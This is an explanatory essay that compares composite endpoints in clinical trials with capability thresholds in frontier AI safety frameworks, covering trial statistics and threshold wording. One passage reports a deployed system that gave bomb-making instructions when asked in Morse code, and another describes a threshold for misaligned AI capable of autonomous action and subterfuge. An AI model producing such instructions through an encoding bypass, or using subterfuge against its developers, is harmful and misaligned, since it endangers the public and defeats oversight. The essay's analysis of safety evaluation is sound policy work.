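# Defining dangerous-capability thresholds for frontier AI, with lessons from composite trial endpoints

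## Composite endpoints and capability thresholds: what each is for

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI developer, or a law, treats a model as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to a person with a basic science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, write thresholds like this into published safety policies. Deciding whether a new model has crossed one is often hard, because the thresholds are short passages of ordinary language and the tests cover only some of the abilities described.

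Clinical trialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. To find out whether a heart drug works, they often combine several kinds of event, such as death, heart attack and stroke, into one composite endpoint. They define each event and ask independent experts to judge whether a patient's illness meets the definition. They have also documented many of their mistakes.

### How a composite endpoint works

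In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to two or more groups, or arms. One arm gets the new treatment and another gets a placebo or the existing treatment. Because assignment is random, the arms should differ only in their treatment and by luck, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in later health to the treatment. The endpoint is the outcome they measure to compare the arms, such as death or blood pressure after six months.

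A composite endpoint consists of multiple events that researchers treat as one, as Williams explains in *Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. The standard example in cardiology is "major adverse cardiovascular events". The events included vary between trials. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (2022) lists death, stroke, heart attack or revascularisation (a procedure to restore blood flow through a blocked artery). A simpler version leaves out revascularisation.

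The main attraction of a composite endpoint is that it allows a smaller trial. Suppose a drug cuts the rate of events by 20%. By the usual formula, a trial with two equal arms needs about 630 events to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the conventional 5% significance level. If 6% of patients die during the study, the researchers must enrol about 10,500 people to observe 630 deaths. If 15% die or have a heart attack or stroke, they need only about 4,200. The smaller trial is enough only if the drug reduces the combined events about as much as it reduces deaths, which is one of the conditions for a sound composite. *Interpreting composite endpoints in health research* gives another reason for combining outcomes, which is that a treatment may affect patients in more than one way.

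Many of these trials analyse the time to first event. A patient who has a stroke in month 4 and a heart attack in month 9, then dies in month 14, is counted once, at month 4, and the later events add nothing to the composite. A patient who dies in month 4 is counted the same way. Someone who finishes the study with none of the three counts as event-free up to that date. The researchers then compare how fast first events accumulate in each arm.

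### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies and manages severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks follow roughly this chain:

1. **Threat model.** The developer maps a plausible path from a model to a catastrophe, including who would act and what they would need from the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lists expert workshops, forecasting studies and tabletop exercises among the methods.
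2. **Capability threshold.** The developer describes the ability that would open that path.
3. **Evaluation.** Testers find out what the model can do. In an example from Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and the testers measure how much access raises their success rate. That increase is the model's uplift.
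4. **Finding.** The company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.
5. **Safeguards.** If it has, the company tightens security and limits what users can get from the model, or holds back release or further training until its protections are good enough.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. The company commits to a response in advance so that it doesn't add safeguards years too early or start debating them after a model already has the dangerous ability. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do without safeguards. Whether the model is safe enough to release with safeguards is a separate judgement, and some frameworks set separate criteria for it.

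On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold, because with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the finding led to stronger safeguards.

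Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. All but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's contained capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025. However, METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six companies that had promised a framework but published nothing, including Mistral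 AI and Zhipu AI.

By mid-2026 the large developers had rewritten their frameworks at least once, partly because laws in California and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller versions. It also judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

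### Why developers chose capability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from those based on compute, risk or outcomes.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds such a threshold. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum regards compute as at best an initial filter.

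A risk threshold defines how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template: the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, which seems reasonable because the underlying concern is harm. US aviation regulators already use a risk threshold, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some experts at the AI Action Summit doubted AI could copy this soon, because the systems are new and general-purpose and there is little incident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed.

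The arithmetic shows where the trouble lies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the extra yearly harm from AI by adding up over every route of attack *j*:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left( N_j^{AI} P_j^{AI} h_j^{AI} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success, each with and without AI. For cybercrime, they use a baseline of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a tenfold range. They describe their other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

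An outcome threshold specifies intolerable results and the scenarios that lead to them. Assessors then ask whether the model would enable one of those scenarios, as in Meta's framework. In practice, the categories are not always distinct. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as outcome-based because it refers to additional expected harm, and OpenAI's as capability-based because it refers to what the model can do. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

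Capability became the usual basis for thresholds as a compromise, because it tracks danger more closely than compute does and is easier to measure than risk. But a capability threshold leaves out much of the context, such as who will have access to the model and how well defended their targets are. Risk estimates can still help a developer decide where to set the threshold, and Anterola and colleagues intend theirs for this use.

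The idea has also spread beyond single companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes shared standards that would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) highlights the principle that progress past successive capability thresholds should depend on proof of sufficient safeguards, but calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

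### What the two practices share

No published work appears to compare composite endpoints with capability thresholds directly, so the comparison below is original analysis and rests on analogy. The two closest works have a broader scope. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician with clinical trial experience, compares the two industries but mentions endpoints only in passing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts trial methods to experiments on how AI affects human performance. These experiments provide evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but someone still has to make that judgment.

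Composite endpoints and capability thresholds are most alike in that both require a yes-or-no answer about something that varies by degree. A trialist must decide from a hospital record, some blood tests and perhaps a scan whether a patient had a heart attack. Similarly, a developer must decide whether a model can do what the threshold describes, based on benchmark scores, expert opinions and maybe an uplift study.

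In both fields, too, the organisation that pays for the testing has a stake in the result. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* compares the AI lab to a trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, but notes that drug development spreads the work among outside contractors, ethics committees and safety boards, most of which have no standard counterpart in AI. A drug company also has a reason to measure well, because it usually hopes its trial will find a difference and sloppy measurement tends to hide differences. An AI developer lacks that incentive, because it usually hopes its model is below the threshold and a sloppy test makes the model look less capable than it is.

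Missing a trial endpoint or reaching a capability threshold can have large consequences. According to the same essay, clinical trials account for about a third of the cost of a $1 billion drug approval, and a failed endpoint can mean losing that money. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced as Astra neared that level adds about 20% in computing overhead.

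### Where the analogy strains

Trialists can learn that a drug works by comparing two groups, without settling whether a 10% event rate is high or low. A developer has to judge a single model against a written description. The closest thing to a control arm is the threshold's baseline, meaning what people could do without the model, and developers define it differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes beyond what existing tools, including other companies' models, already allowed. If the baseline moves, each new model can add a little risk without crossing the threshold while the total risk keeps growing, which the Forum calls "risk creep."

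A trial event such as a stroke occurs on a particular day and leaves traces, while a capability is a disposition, something a model would do under the right conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) pairs this account with a distinction between competence (having the ability) and performance (showing it). Testers see only performance and have to infer competence from it.

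Psychologists face the same problem with exams, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes their solution: they treat ability as a hidden quantity that explains success across many tasks. In the simplest model of this kind, the chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, where *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. The inferred ability is only as good as the choice of tasks and the effort put into the test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after the system's release.

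Counting real-world incidents does not remove the difficulty. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a self-driving car company can count its crashes accurately and still not know how safe its system is, unless someone has established how the count relates to safety.

**Counting errors may cancel when a trial compares two arms, but a test of a single model has no second arm to cancel them.** Suppose 10% of untreated patients and 8% of treated patients have a heart attack, a ratio of 0.8. If the experts who review the records miss one case in ten in both arms, they will record 9% and 7.2%, and the ratio stays the same. If they instead add false cases amounting to 2% of patients in each arm, they will record 12% and 10%, which makes the drug look slightly less effective but still beneficial. The errors cancel only when they affect both arms equally, which is a large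 part of why trialists try to keep reviewers from knowing who got the drug.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at success on half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that would solve 55% with good tools solves 45% because the testers set it up badly, so it is wrongly judged to be below the threshold. No comparison group shares the error, so it doesn't cancel out. An uplift study, which compares novices with and without the model, restores some protection against scoring errors, since a harsh marker is harsh to both groups. But poor elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability, still lowers only the scores of the group that has the model.

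**Models change within months.** Phase 3 trials, the large trials before approval, last 3.8 years on average according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, and the drug normally stays the same throughout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many existing trial guidelines assume a static treatment, whereas developers update AI systems, alter their prompts and release newly fine-tuned variants. It advises researchers to keep the model version fixed for the length of a study. This protects the study, but the company may be selling a different model by the time the results are in. Company policies change too. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework from February to May 2026 alone. A Phase 3 trial of average length that began when Anthropic published the first version, in September 2023,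 would still be running.

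## Choosing the components of a composite endpoint

Trialists have to choose which events go into a composite endpoint before they can define or count them. The writers of a capability threshold make a similar choice when they decide which abilities to list. Trialists have argued about how to choose for more than twenty years, and several research groups have evaluated the choices made in published trials.

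### Why trialists combine events

The main reason is the smaller trial, and the saving depends on how common the events are. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each of two equal arms is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, [\,p_C(1-p_C) + p_T(1-p_T)\,]}{(p_C - p_T)^2}$$

Here *p<sub>C</sub>* is the share of control patients who have the event and *p<sub>T</sub>* is the share of treated patients who do. The *z* terms depend on how much risk of error the trialists accept. For two-sided 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real), they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

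Suppose a drug cuts risk by 20%. If 2% of control patients die, 1.6% of treated patients will, and the formula gives about 17,300 patients per arm. If 10% of control patients have the event, 8% of treated patients will, and the formula gives about 3,200 per arm. In a similar hypothetical example that a cardiologist gave Williams, a trial would need 40,000 patients if it counted only heart attacks, 20,000 if it also counted hospital admissions, and 5,000 if it counted revascularisation too.

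A composite also lets trialists avoid relying on a single outcome. A drug that prevents blood clots might reduce heart attacks, strokes or deaths, and nobody may know in advance which. The trialists could test each outcome separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives figures for a drug that has no effect. The chance that it looks beneficial is 2.5% with one endpoint, but the chance that it looks beneficial on at least one endpoint rises to about 5% with two independent endpoints and about 22% with ten. A single test of a composite keeps the chance at 2.5%.

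The remaining reason is that death is a competing event, meaning one that stops another from happening. Suppose 200 of 1,000 untreated people develop diabetes during a trial. A drug does nothing to prevent diabetes but kills 100 of 1,000 people early on. If the other 900 have the usual risk, 180 of them develop diabetes, and the drug appears to have prevented 20 cases. Counting "diabetes or death" gives 280 events with the drug and 200 without it, which reveals the harm. *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management* explains that heart failure trials combine fatal and non-fatal events partly for this reason.

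### Three conditions for a sound composite

A smaller trial is no bargain if nobody can interpret its result. Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues (2005), in *Validity of composite end points in clinical trials*, gave doctors three questions to ask about a composite:

- Do patients regard the components as similarly important?
- Did the more and less important components occur about equally often?
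- Is the treatment likely to reduce the risk of each component by a similar proportion?

The more clearly the answers are no, the more a doctor should look at the components separately.

**Importance.** Patients seldom care equally about every component of a composite endpoint. The more the components differ in importance to patients, the more it matters how a reduction in risk is divided among them. One trial of aspirin, given around the time of surgery on the neck arteries, combined death with stroke, which many patients think is nearly as bad as dying. A trial in chronic lung disease combined death, mechanical ventilation and the need for a course of steroids. Montori and colleagues doubted that these belonged together, because patients would probably find a short course of steroids trivial compared with the other two.

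**Frequency.** This matters because of how the arithmetic works. When each patient counts once, at the first event, the relative risk reduction for the composite is a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_j w_j R_j$$

*R<sub>j</sub>* is the reduction in first events of type *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that type's share of first events in the control arm. Suppose chest pain makes up 90% of first events and falls by 40%, while death makes up 10% and rises by 10%. The composite falls by 35%, so the trial looks like a success. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials in Chronic Kidney Disease* found a pattern consistent with this in real trials. How far a composite misrepresented the effect on a chosen reference event depended on how common that event was and how large the composite effect was, not on the number or type of components.

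The frequency condition conflicts somewhat with the reason for combining events, since trialists often add common events because deaths are rare. But a composite that meets the condition can still make a trial much smaller. If three events each affect a different 2% of control patients, the composite rate is 6%. To detect the same 20% reduction, the trial then needs about 5,600 patients per arm, instead of 17,300 with only one of the events.

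If a capability threshold lists several alternative abilities, a model crosses it by reaching whichever is easiest, much as the most common event dominates a composite endpoint. If the easiest ability is also the least dangerous, we learn little from the crossing about whether the model has the most dangerous one.

**Effect.** Trialists usually argue from biology that a treatment should affect all the components alike. The investigators in CAPRIE, a trial comparing aspirin with another anti-clotting drug, pointed out that ischaemic stroke, heart attack and vascular death have similar biological causes, and cited an analysis of 142 earlier trials. Montori and colleagues thought this argument was good but not sufficient. A trial of the blood pressure drug losartan justified its composite in the same way, but strokes fell by 25% and cardiovascular deaths by 11%, while heart attacks rose by 7%.

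A component that the drug doesn't affect can also defeat the purpose of combining events. The drug that cuts deaths from 2% to 1.6% would cut the composite only from 10% to 9.6% if the composite also included hospital admissions that affect another 8% of patients in both arms. The formula then gives a sample size of about 86,700 patients per arm, five times as many as for death alone.

Montori and colleagues describe one trial that does well on frequency and effect, and another that fails all three conditions. The first, HOPE, compared the drug ramipril with a placebo in 9,297 people at high risk of heart trouble. Ramipril reduced cardiovascular deaths from 8.1% to 6.1%, heart attacks from 12.3% to 9.9% and strokes from 4.9% to 3.4%. The relative reductions were similar, at 26%, 20% and 32%, so the composite fairly summarizes the drug's effect.

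TIME compared invasive treatment with drug treatment in 301 people aged 75 or over who had severe angina, which is chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart. Its composite endpoint was death, non-fatal heart attack or hospital admission for an acute heart problem, and it occurred in 25.5% of the invasive group and 64.2% of the drug group. The invasive group had 78 fewer admissions and six fewer heart attacks, but five more deaths. The investigators had expected some extra early deaths from surgery. The composite result alone doesn't show the difference in deaths, which an elderly patient needs to know about when deciding whether to have the operation.

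### The DREAM trial

The DREAM trial tested whether rosiglitazone, a drug that lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes, could prevent the disease in people at high risk of it. The investigators randomly assigned 5,269 adults in 21 countries to the drug or a placebo and followed them for a median of three years (DREAM Trial Investigators, 2006, *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes*). The primary endpoint was diabetes or death from any cause. The investigators included death because people who died might have developed diabetes at a different rate from those who survived.

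The composite endpoint occurred in 306 people on rosiglitazone (11.6%) and 686 on placebo (26.0%). The hazard ratios below compare how fast events accumulated in the two arms, and a value under 1 favours the drug.

| Outcome | People affected, both arms | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 992 | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.46) |
| Diabetes | 938 | 0.38 (0.33 to 0.44) |
| Death | 63 | 0.91 (0.55 to 1.49) |

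Cases of diabetes outnumbered deaths by about 15 to 1, so the composite result is almost exactly the diabetes result. The confidence interval for death runs from a 45% reduction to a 49% increase, and the paper reports that deaths did not differ between the arms. Yet its discussion describes the drug as reducing the risk of "diabetes or death" by 60%, which a hurried reader could take as evidence that the drug saves lives.

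Montori, Isley and Guyatt (2007), in *Waking up from the DREAM of preventing diabetes with drugs*, called that reading a mistake and said doctors should consider the 62% reduction in diabetes instead. They also found the worry about competing deaths implausible. The results support them, because 63 deaths in total could not explain a gap of 380 people between the arms. But the investigators couldn't have known that when they designed the trial. Troglitazone, an earlier drug of the same class, had left the market because it damaged the liver, so counting deaths was a reasonable precaution. The problem was putting death in the headline result, when the investigators could have reported diabetes as the finding and death as a check on it.

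The composite also left out an important harm, heart failure, which developed in 14 people on rosiglitazone and two on placebo. The investigators estimated that treating 1,000 people for three years would prevent about 144 cases of diabetes and cause four or five cases of heart failure. The American College of Cardiology's *Diabetes Reduction Assessment With Ramipril and Rosiglitazone Medication* (2010) notes a trend toward more cardiovascular events overall, partly because of the heart failure cases.

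Even the diabetes result is open to question. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood sugar, which rosiglitazone lowers directly, so the drug may have been treating early diabetes rather than preventing it. Montori, Isley and Guyatt add that no trial had shown that using drugs to prevent the diagnosis also prevents the complications patients fear.

### What surveys of published trials found

DREAM was not unusual. *Composite outcomes in randomized trials* (Freemantle, Calvert and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 167 trials with 300,276 patients, published in nine journals from 1997 to 2001. All had a composite primary endpoint that included death from any cause. In 60 trials (36%), the composite result was statistically significant but the result for death was not. Both were significant in only 19 trials (11%).

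Those figures are less damning than they look, because trialists combine events when they expect too few deaths to test a drug on deaths alone. Even many drugs that do save lives can therefore be expected to show no significant effect on death. More seriously, Freemantle and colleagues judged the reporting generally inadequate, because it implied that results applied to the individual components when the trial had shown them only for the composite.

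Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues (2007), in *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, looked more closely at the components used in 114 cardiovascular trials published in six leading journals between January 2002 and June 2003. Eleven doctors sorted the trials' 72 outcomes into five levels of importance to patients. The researchers then compared how often outcomes at each level occurred in control patients and how much treatment reduced them.

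| Importance to patients | Example | Median rate in control arms | Average relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Death from any cause | 3.3% | 8% |
| Critical | Large heart attack | 3.3% | 7% |
| Major | Non-fatal heart attack | 3.7% | 15% |
| Moderate | Revascularisation | 12.3% | 25% |
| Minor | Undefined non-fatal angina | 8.0% | 33% |

Treatment tended to produce larger reductions in events that mattered less to patients, and events at the two lowest levels of importance were also the most common. Of the 84 composites with enough data, 45 combined components that differed moderately or greatly in both importance and treatment effect. Only 12 had little or no difference in either. Industry funding made no significant difference.

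Ferreira-González and colleagues then examined what the lesser events had added in 46 composites that mixed serious events with moderate or minor ones and had the necessary data. Twenty-seven showed a statistically significant effect, but only seven did so on fatal, critical and major events alone. Part of that drop is inevitable, because removing events makes any analysis less sensitive. But the median relative reduction also grew as less serious events were included, from 13% for fatal and critical events to 17% with major events added and 24% for the full composite. Loss of sensitivity alone would not be expected to produce that trend.

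One of their examples is a trial of radiation for 120 patients whose bypass grafts had narrowed again inside a stent, a small tube that holds the vessel open. The composite endpoint was cardiac death, a serious type of heart attack or another procedure on the same vessel. It occurred 43 times with placebo and 22 times with radiation. Deaths and heart attacks accounted for six of the 43 and five of the 22. The trial therefore showed that radiation prevents repeat procedures, but provided almost no evidence about whether it prevents deaths or heart attacks.

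The doctors who ranked the outcomes were guessing what patients value, with published estimates as a guide. Ferreira-González and colleagues list their categories so that readers can disagree with them. Few patients would consider a repeat procedure as bad as death, so the main pattern probably does not depend on the finer judgements.

In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) examined 40 trials published in 2008, 29 of them cardiovascular. They judged that 28 of the trials combined components of clearly different importance, and 20 of those grouped death with hospital admission or a procedure that required it. Only seven reports discussed the choice of components, and only one gave a good reason for it. That trial, which concerned intravenous drips, combined leakage into the tissue with inflammation of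 the vein because the inflammation is hard to diagnose and may cause the leakage, so counting either one catches cases that staff would otherwise miss.

Cordoba and colleagues also read the abstracts' conclusions. In 16 trials, the effect on the composite was significant but the effect on the most important component was not. Eleven of those abstracts implied that the treatment had worked on the most important component. Two listed the components with "and", as if each had improved, and the other nine used a name for the whole group, such as "major cardiovascular events". In another trial, the composite result favoured the treatment even though it significantly increased deaths.

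### Whether practice has improved

More recent surveys suggest that the choice of components has improved little. Shaikh, Ochani and colleagues (2020), in *Contribution of individual components to composite end points in contemporary cardiovascular randomized controlled trials*, again searched six high-impact journals. About 80% of the trials reported complete data for every component, compared with 68% in the sample from 2002 and 2003. But 147 trials, or 46.5%, still included a "soft" (less clinically significant) endpoint. Death was the most common component but contributed least to the composite's estimated effect, while revascularisation contributed most.

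Even reporting may not have improved generally. In *Definition and reporting of composite outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, Mozetic, Pacheco and colleagues found 28 drug trials from 2020 and 2021 with a composite primary endpoint. Only 17 reported a result for every component, and none discussed the limitations of using a composite. The trialists used the term "major adverse cardiac events" for five different sets of components. The sample is small and covers one disease, so it doesn't show that reporting got worse, but these trials appeared fifteen years after Montori and colleagues published their conditions.

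The same problems occur outside cardiology. *Composite adverse outcomes in obstetric studies* covers 156 trials published from 1999 to 2019, with composites of 2 to 16 components. The components often differed in severity and frequency, and treatments were unlikely to affect them equally. *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* covers 194 trials from 2012 to 2022, of which 39.1% used composites. Only 43.4% of the trials with composites had estimated effects in the same direction for all components.

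The critical care review also contains some evidence in favour of composites. Trials that used them were smaller (a median of 409 patients against 584) but reported significant results about as often (19.7% against 17.8%, a difference easily due to chance). If critical care trialists were using composites mainly to manufacture positive findings, the results suggest that this was not working.

*Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials published in 2019–2020* compared the effect on the composite with the effect on death in 91 trials. It found at least suggestive evidence of a mismatch in 23. In 17 of these, the composite understated the effect on death, and in the other six it pointed in the opposite direction. The composite did not significantly overstate the effect on death in any trial. That is somewhat reassuring, but overstatement is hard to demonstrate when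 there are few deaths, because the estimated effect on death is then imprecise. The six reversals are more worrying, since a doctor who trusted the composite in those trials could choose the treatment with more deaths.

### The case for composites and the official guidance

Most critics don't want to abolish composites. The alternative is often a trial too large to run, or one that measures a single event and ignores others that patients care about. Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024) argue in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* that combining important outcomes can make worthwhile benefits easier to detect and saves trialists from ranking them. Freemantle, who led the 2003 survey, is a co-author. Other statisticians would rather rank the outcomes and compare patients on the worst one first.

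*The need for further guidance on the handling of multiple outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of the methods literature, reports advice that goes beyond the conditions of Montori and colleagues. Components should be biologically related but not highly correlated, because a highly correlated component adds few patients to the composite's count. If 6% of patients have one event and 6% have another, the composite rate is 12% when no patient has both, but it stays at 6% when the same patients have both.

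ICH E9, the 1998 international guideline on trial statistics, covers composites briefly. It presents them as an option when trialists cannot settle on one primary measurement. Under the guideline, trialists should specify in the protocol how they will combine the components. An addendum, which the FDA issued in 2021, covers events that interrupt a trial's measurements. One approach it describes is to make such an event, for example death, part of the endpoint, as the DREAM investigators did.

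The FDA's guidance is more detailed, though it does not bind drug companies. The FDA considers a composite suitable when several outcomes matter and the trialists expect the treatment to affect all of them. The result describes the overall benefit well if the components are of reasonably similar importance, but not if their importance differs a lot and the benefit falls mainly on the least important one. The FDA also warns that a drug can improve the composite while making a more serious component worse. For these reasons, it considers examining the components always necessary. To claim an effect on a specific component, a company must plan that test in advance and correct for the extra chance of a false positive. In July 2026 the FDA still listed the October 2022 version as final.

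The FDA is more permissive about frequency than Montori and colleagues. It does not require components to occur about equally often, and it expressly allows trialists to include a rare but critical event such as death, which they can also test separately as a secondary endpoint. That seems the better rule for an event too serious to leave out. But a composite that follows the FDA's advice can still provide almost no information about its most serious component, so it is important to examine each component's results separately.

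## How AI thresholds join their components

A composite endpoint joins its events with OR, so any one of them is enough to meet it. Some capability thresholds also offer alternatives, some list conditions that must all hold (AND), and many do both in one sentence. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether one of the company's safeguard requirements contained an AND.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a method that can produce both AND and OR thresholds. The company looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. A path with several steps requires a capability for every step, so AND should join the steps. Any one of several separate paths is enough to cause harm, so OR should join the paths.

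### Anthropic: replacing researchers or doubling progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, contains a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. With *R* for replacement, *D* for doubling and *P* for the plausible link to automation, the rule is

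$$\text{crossed} = R \lor (D \land P)$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

*P* is meant to exclude other causes. A company that doubled its progress by hiring more people or buying more chips would not cross the threshold. The link only has to be plausible, so Anthropic need not prove that automation caused the doubling. It also need not wait for the doubling, because *D* covers progress that it observes or expects. The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a single jump that Anthropic expected to fade might not count.

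The baseline for *D* contains another AND. Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, so it must be double whichever is higher.

A footnote defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one year. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. A 27-fold gain, though three times the normal one, would be only one and a half times the normal rate, since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5.

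Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. For illustration, if progress grew with the square root of research effort because researchers also had to wait for chips to run experiments, they would have to become four times as productive to double progress.

The two conditions cover only part of the danger Anthropic is worried about. The policy describes the threshold as concerning any field where automated research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI progress could quickly lead to the other threats. A model that transformed weapons research without speeding up AI research would meet neither condition.

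Another threshold in the same policy, for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), joins its components with AND. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on how people use a system, so a company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

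### OpenAI: two ways to be "Critical"

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two alternatives:

- Given tools but no human help, the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits, of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems in the real world.
- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise novel strategies for cyberattacks on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

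A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and so has had zero days to fix. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in. A hardened target is a system whose owners have made it difficult to attack, for instance by installing updates promptly, removing software they don't need and watching for intruders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) cautions that the company's simulated networks do not yet represent hardened targets, because they lack the defences and monitoring that could detect and disrupt a model's attack.

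OR makes the threshold easier to cross, but each qualifier makes it harder by acting as another AND. To meet the zero-day condition, a model must find flaws and turn them into working exploits. The exploits must cover all severity levels and succeed against many systems that are both hardened and critical. Suppose a reviewer has to make five such judgements about a model that meets the condition, and gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the reviewer will conclude that the model meets the condition only 59% of the time.

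OpenAI's lower cybersecurity threshold, High, has a looser structure than Critical, which names only two ways to qualify. A model reaches High by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, "including" by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Because of the word "including", a model that removed the bottlenecks in some other way would also qualify.

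### Google DeepMind: two separate levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, was still the newest listed on its *The Frontier Safety Framework* page in late July. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, shows that the company was still assessing models against these levels.

For AI research, version 3.1 has one level for automation and another for acceleration. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates.

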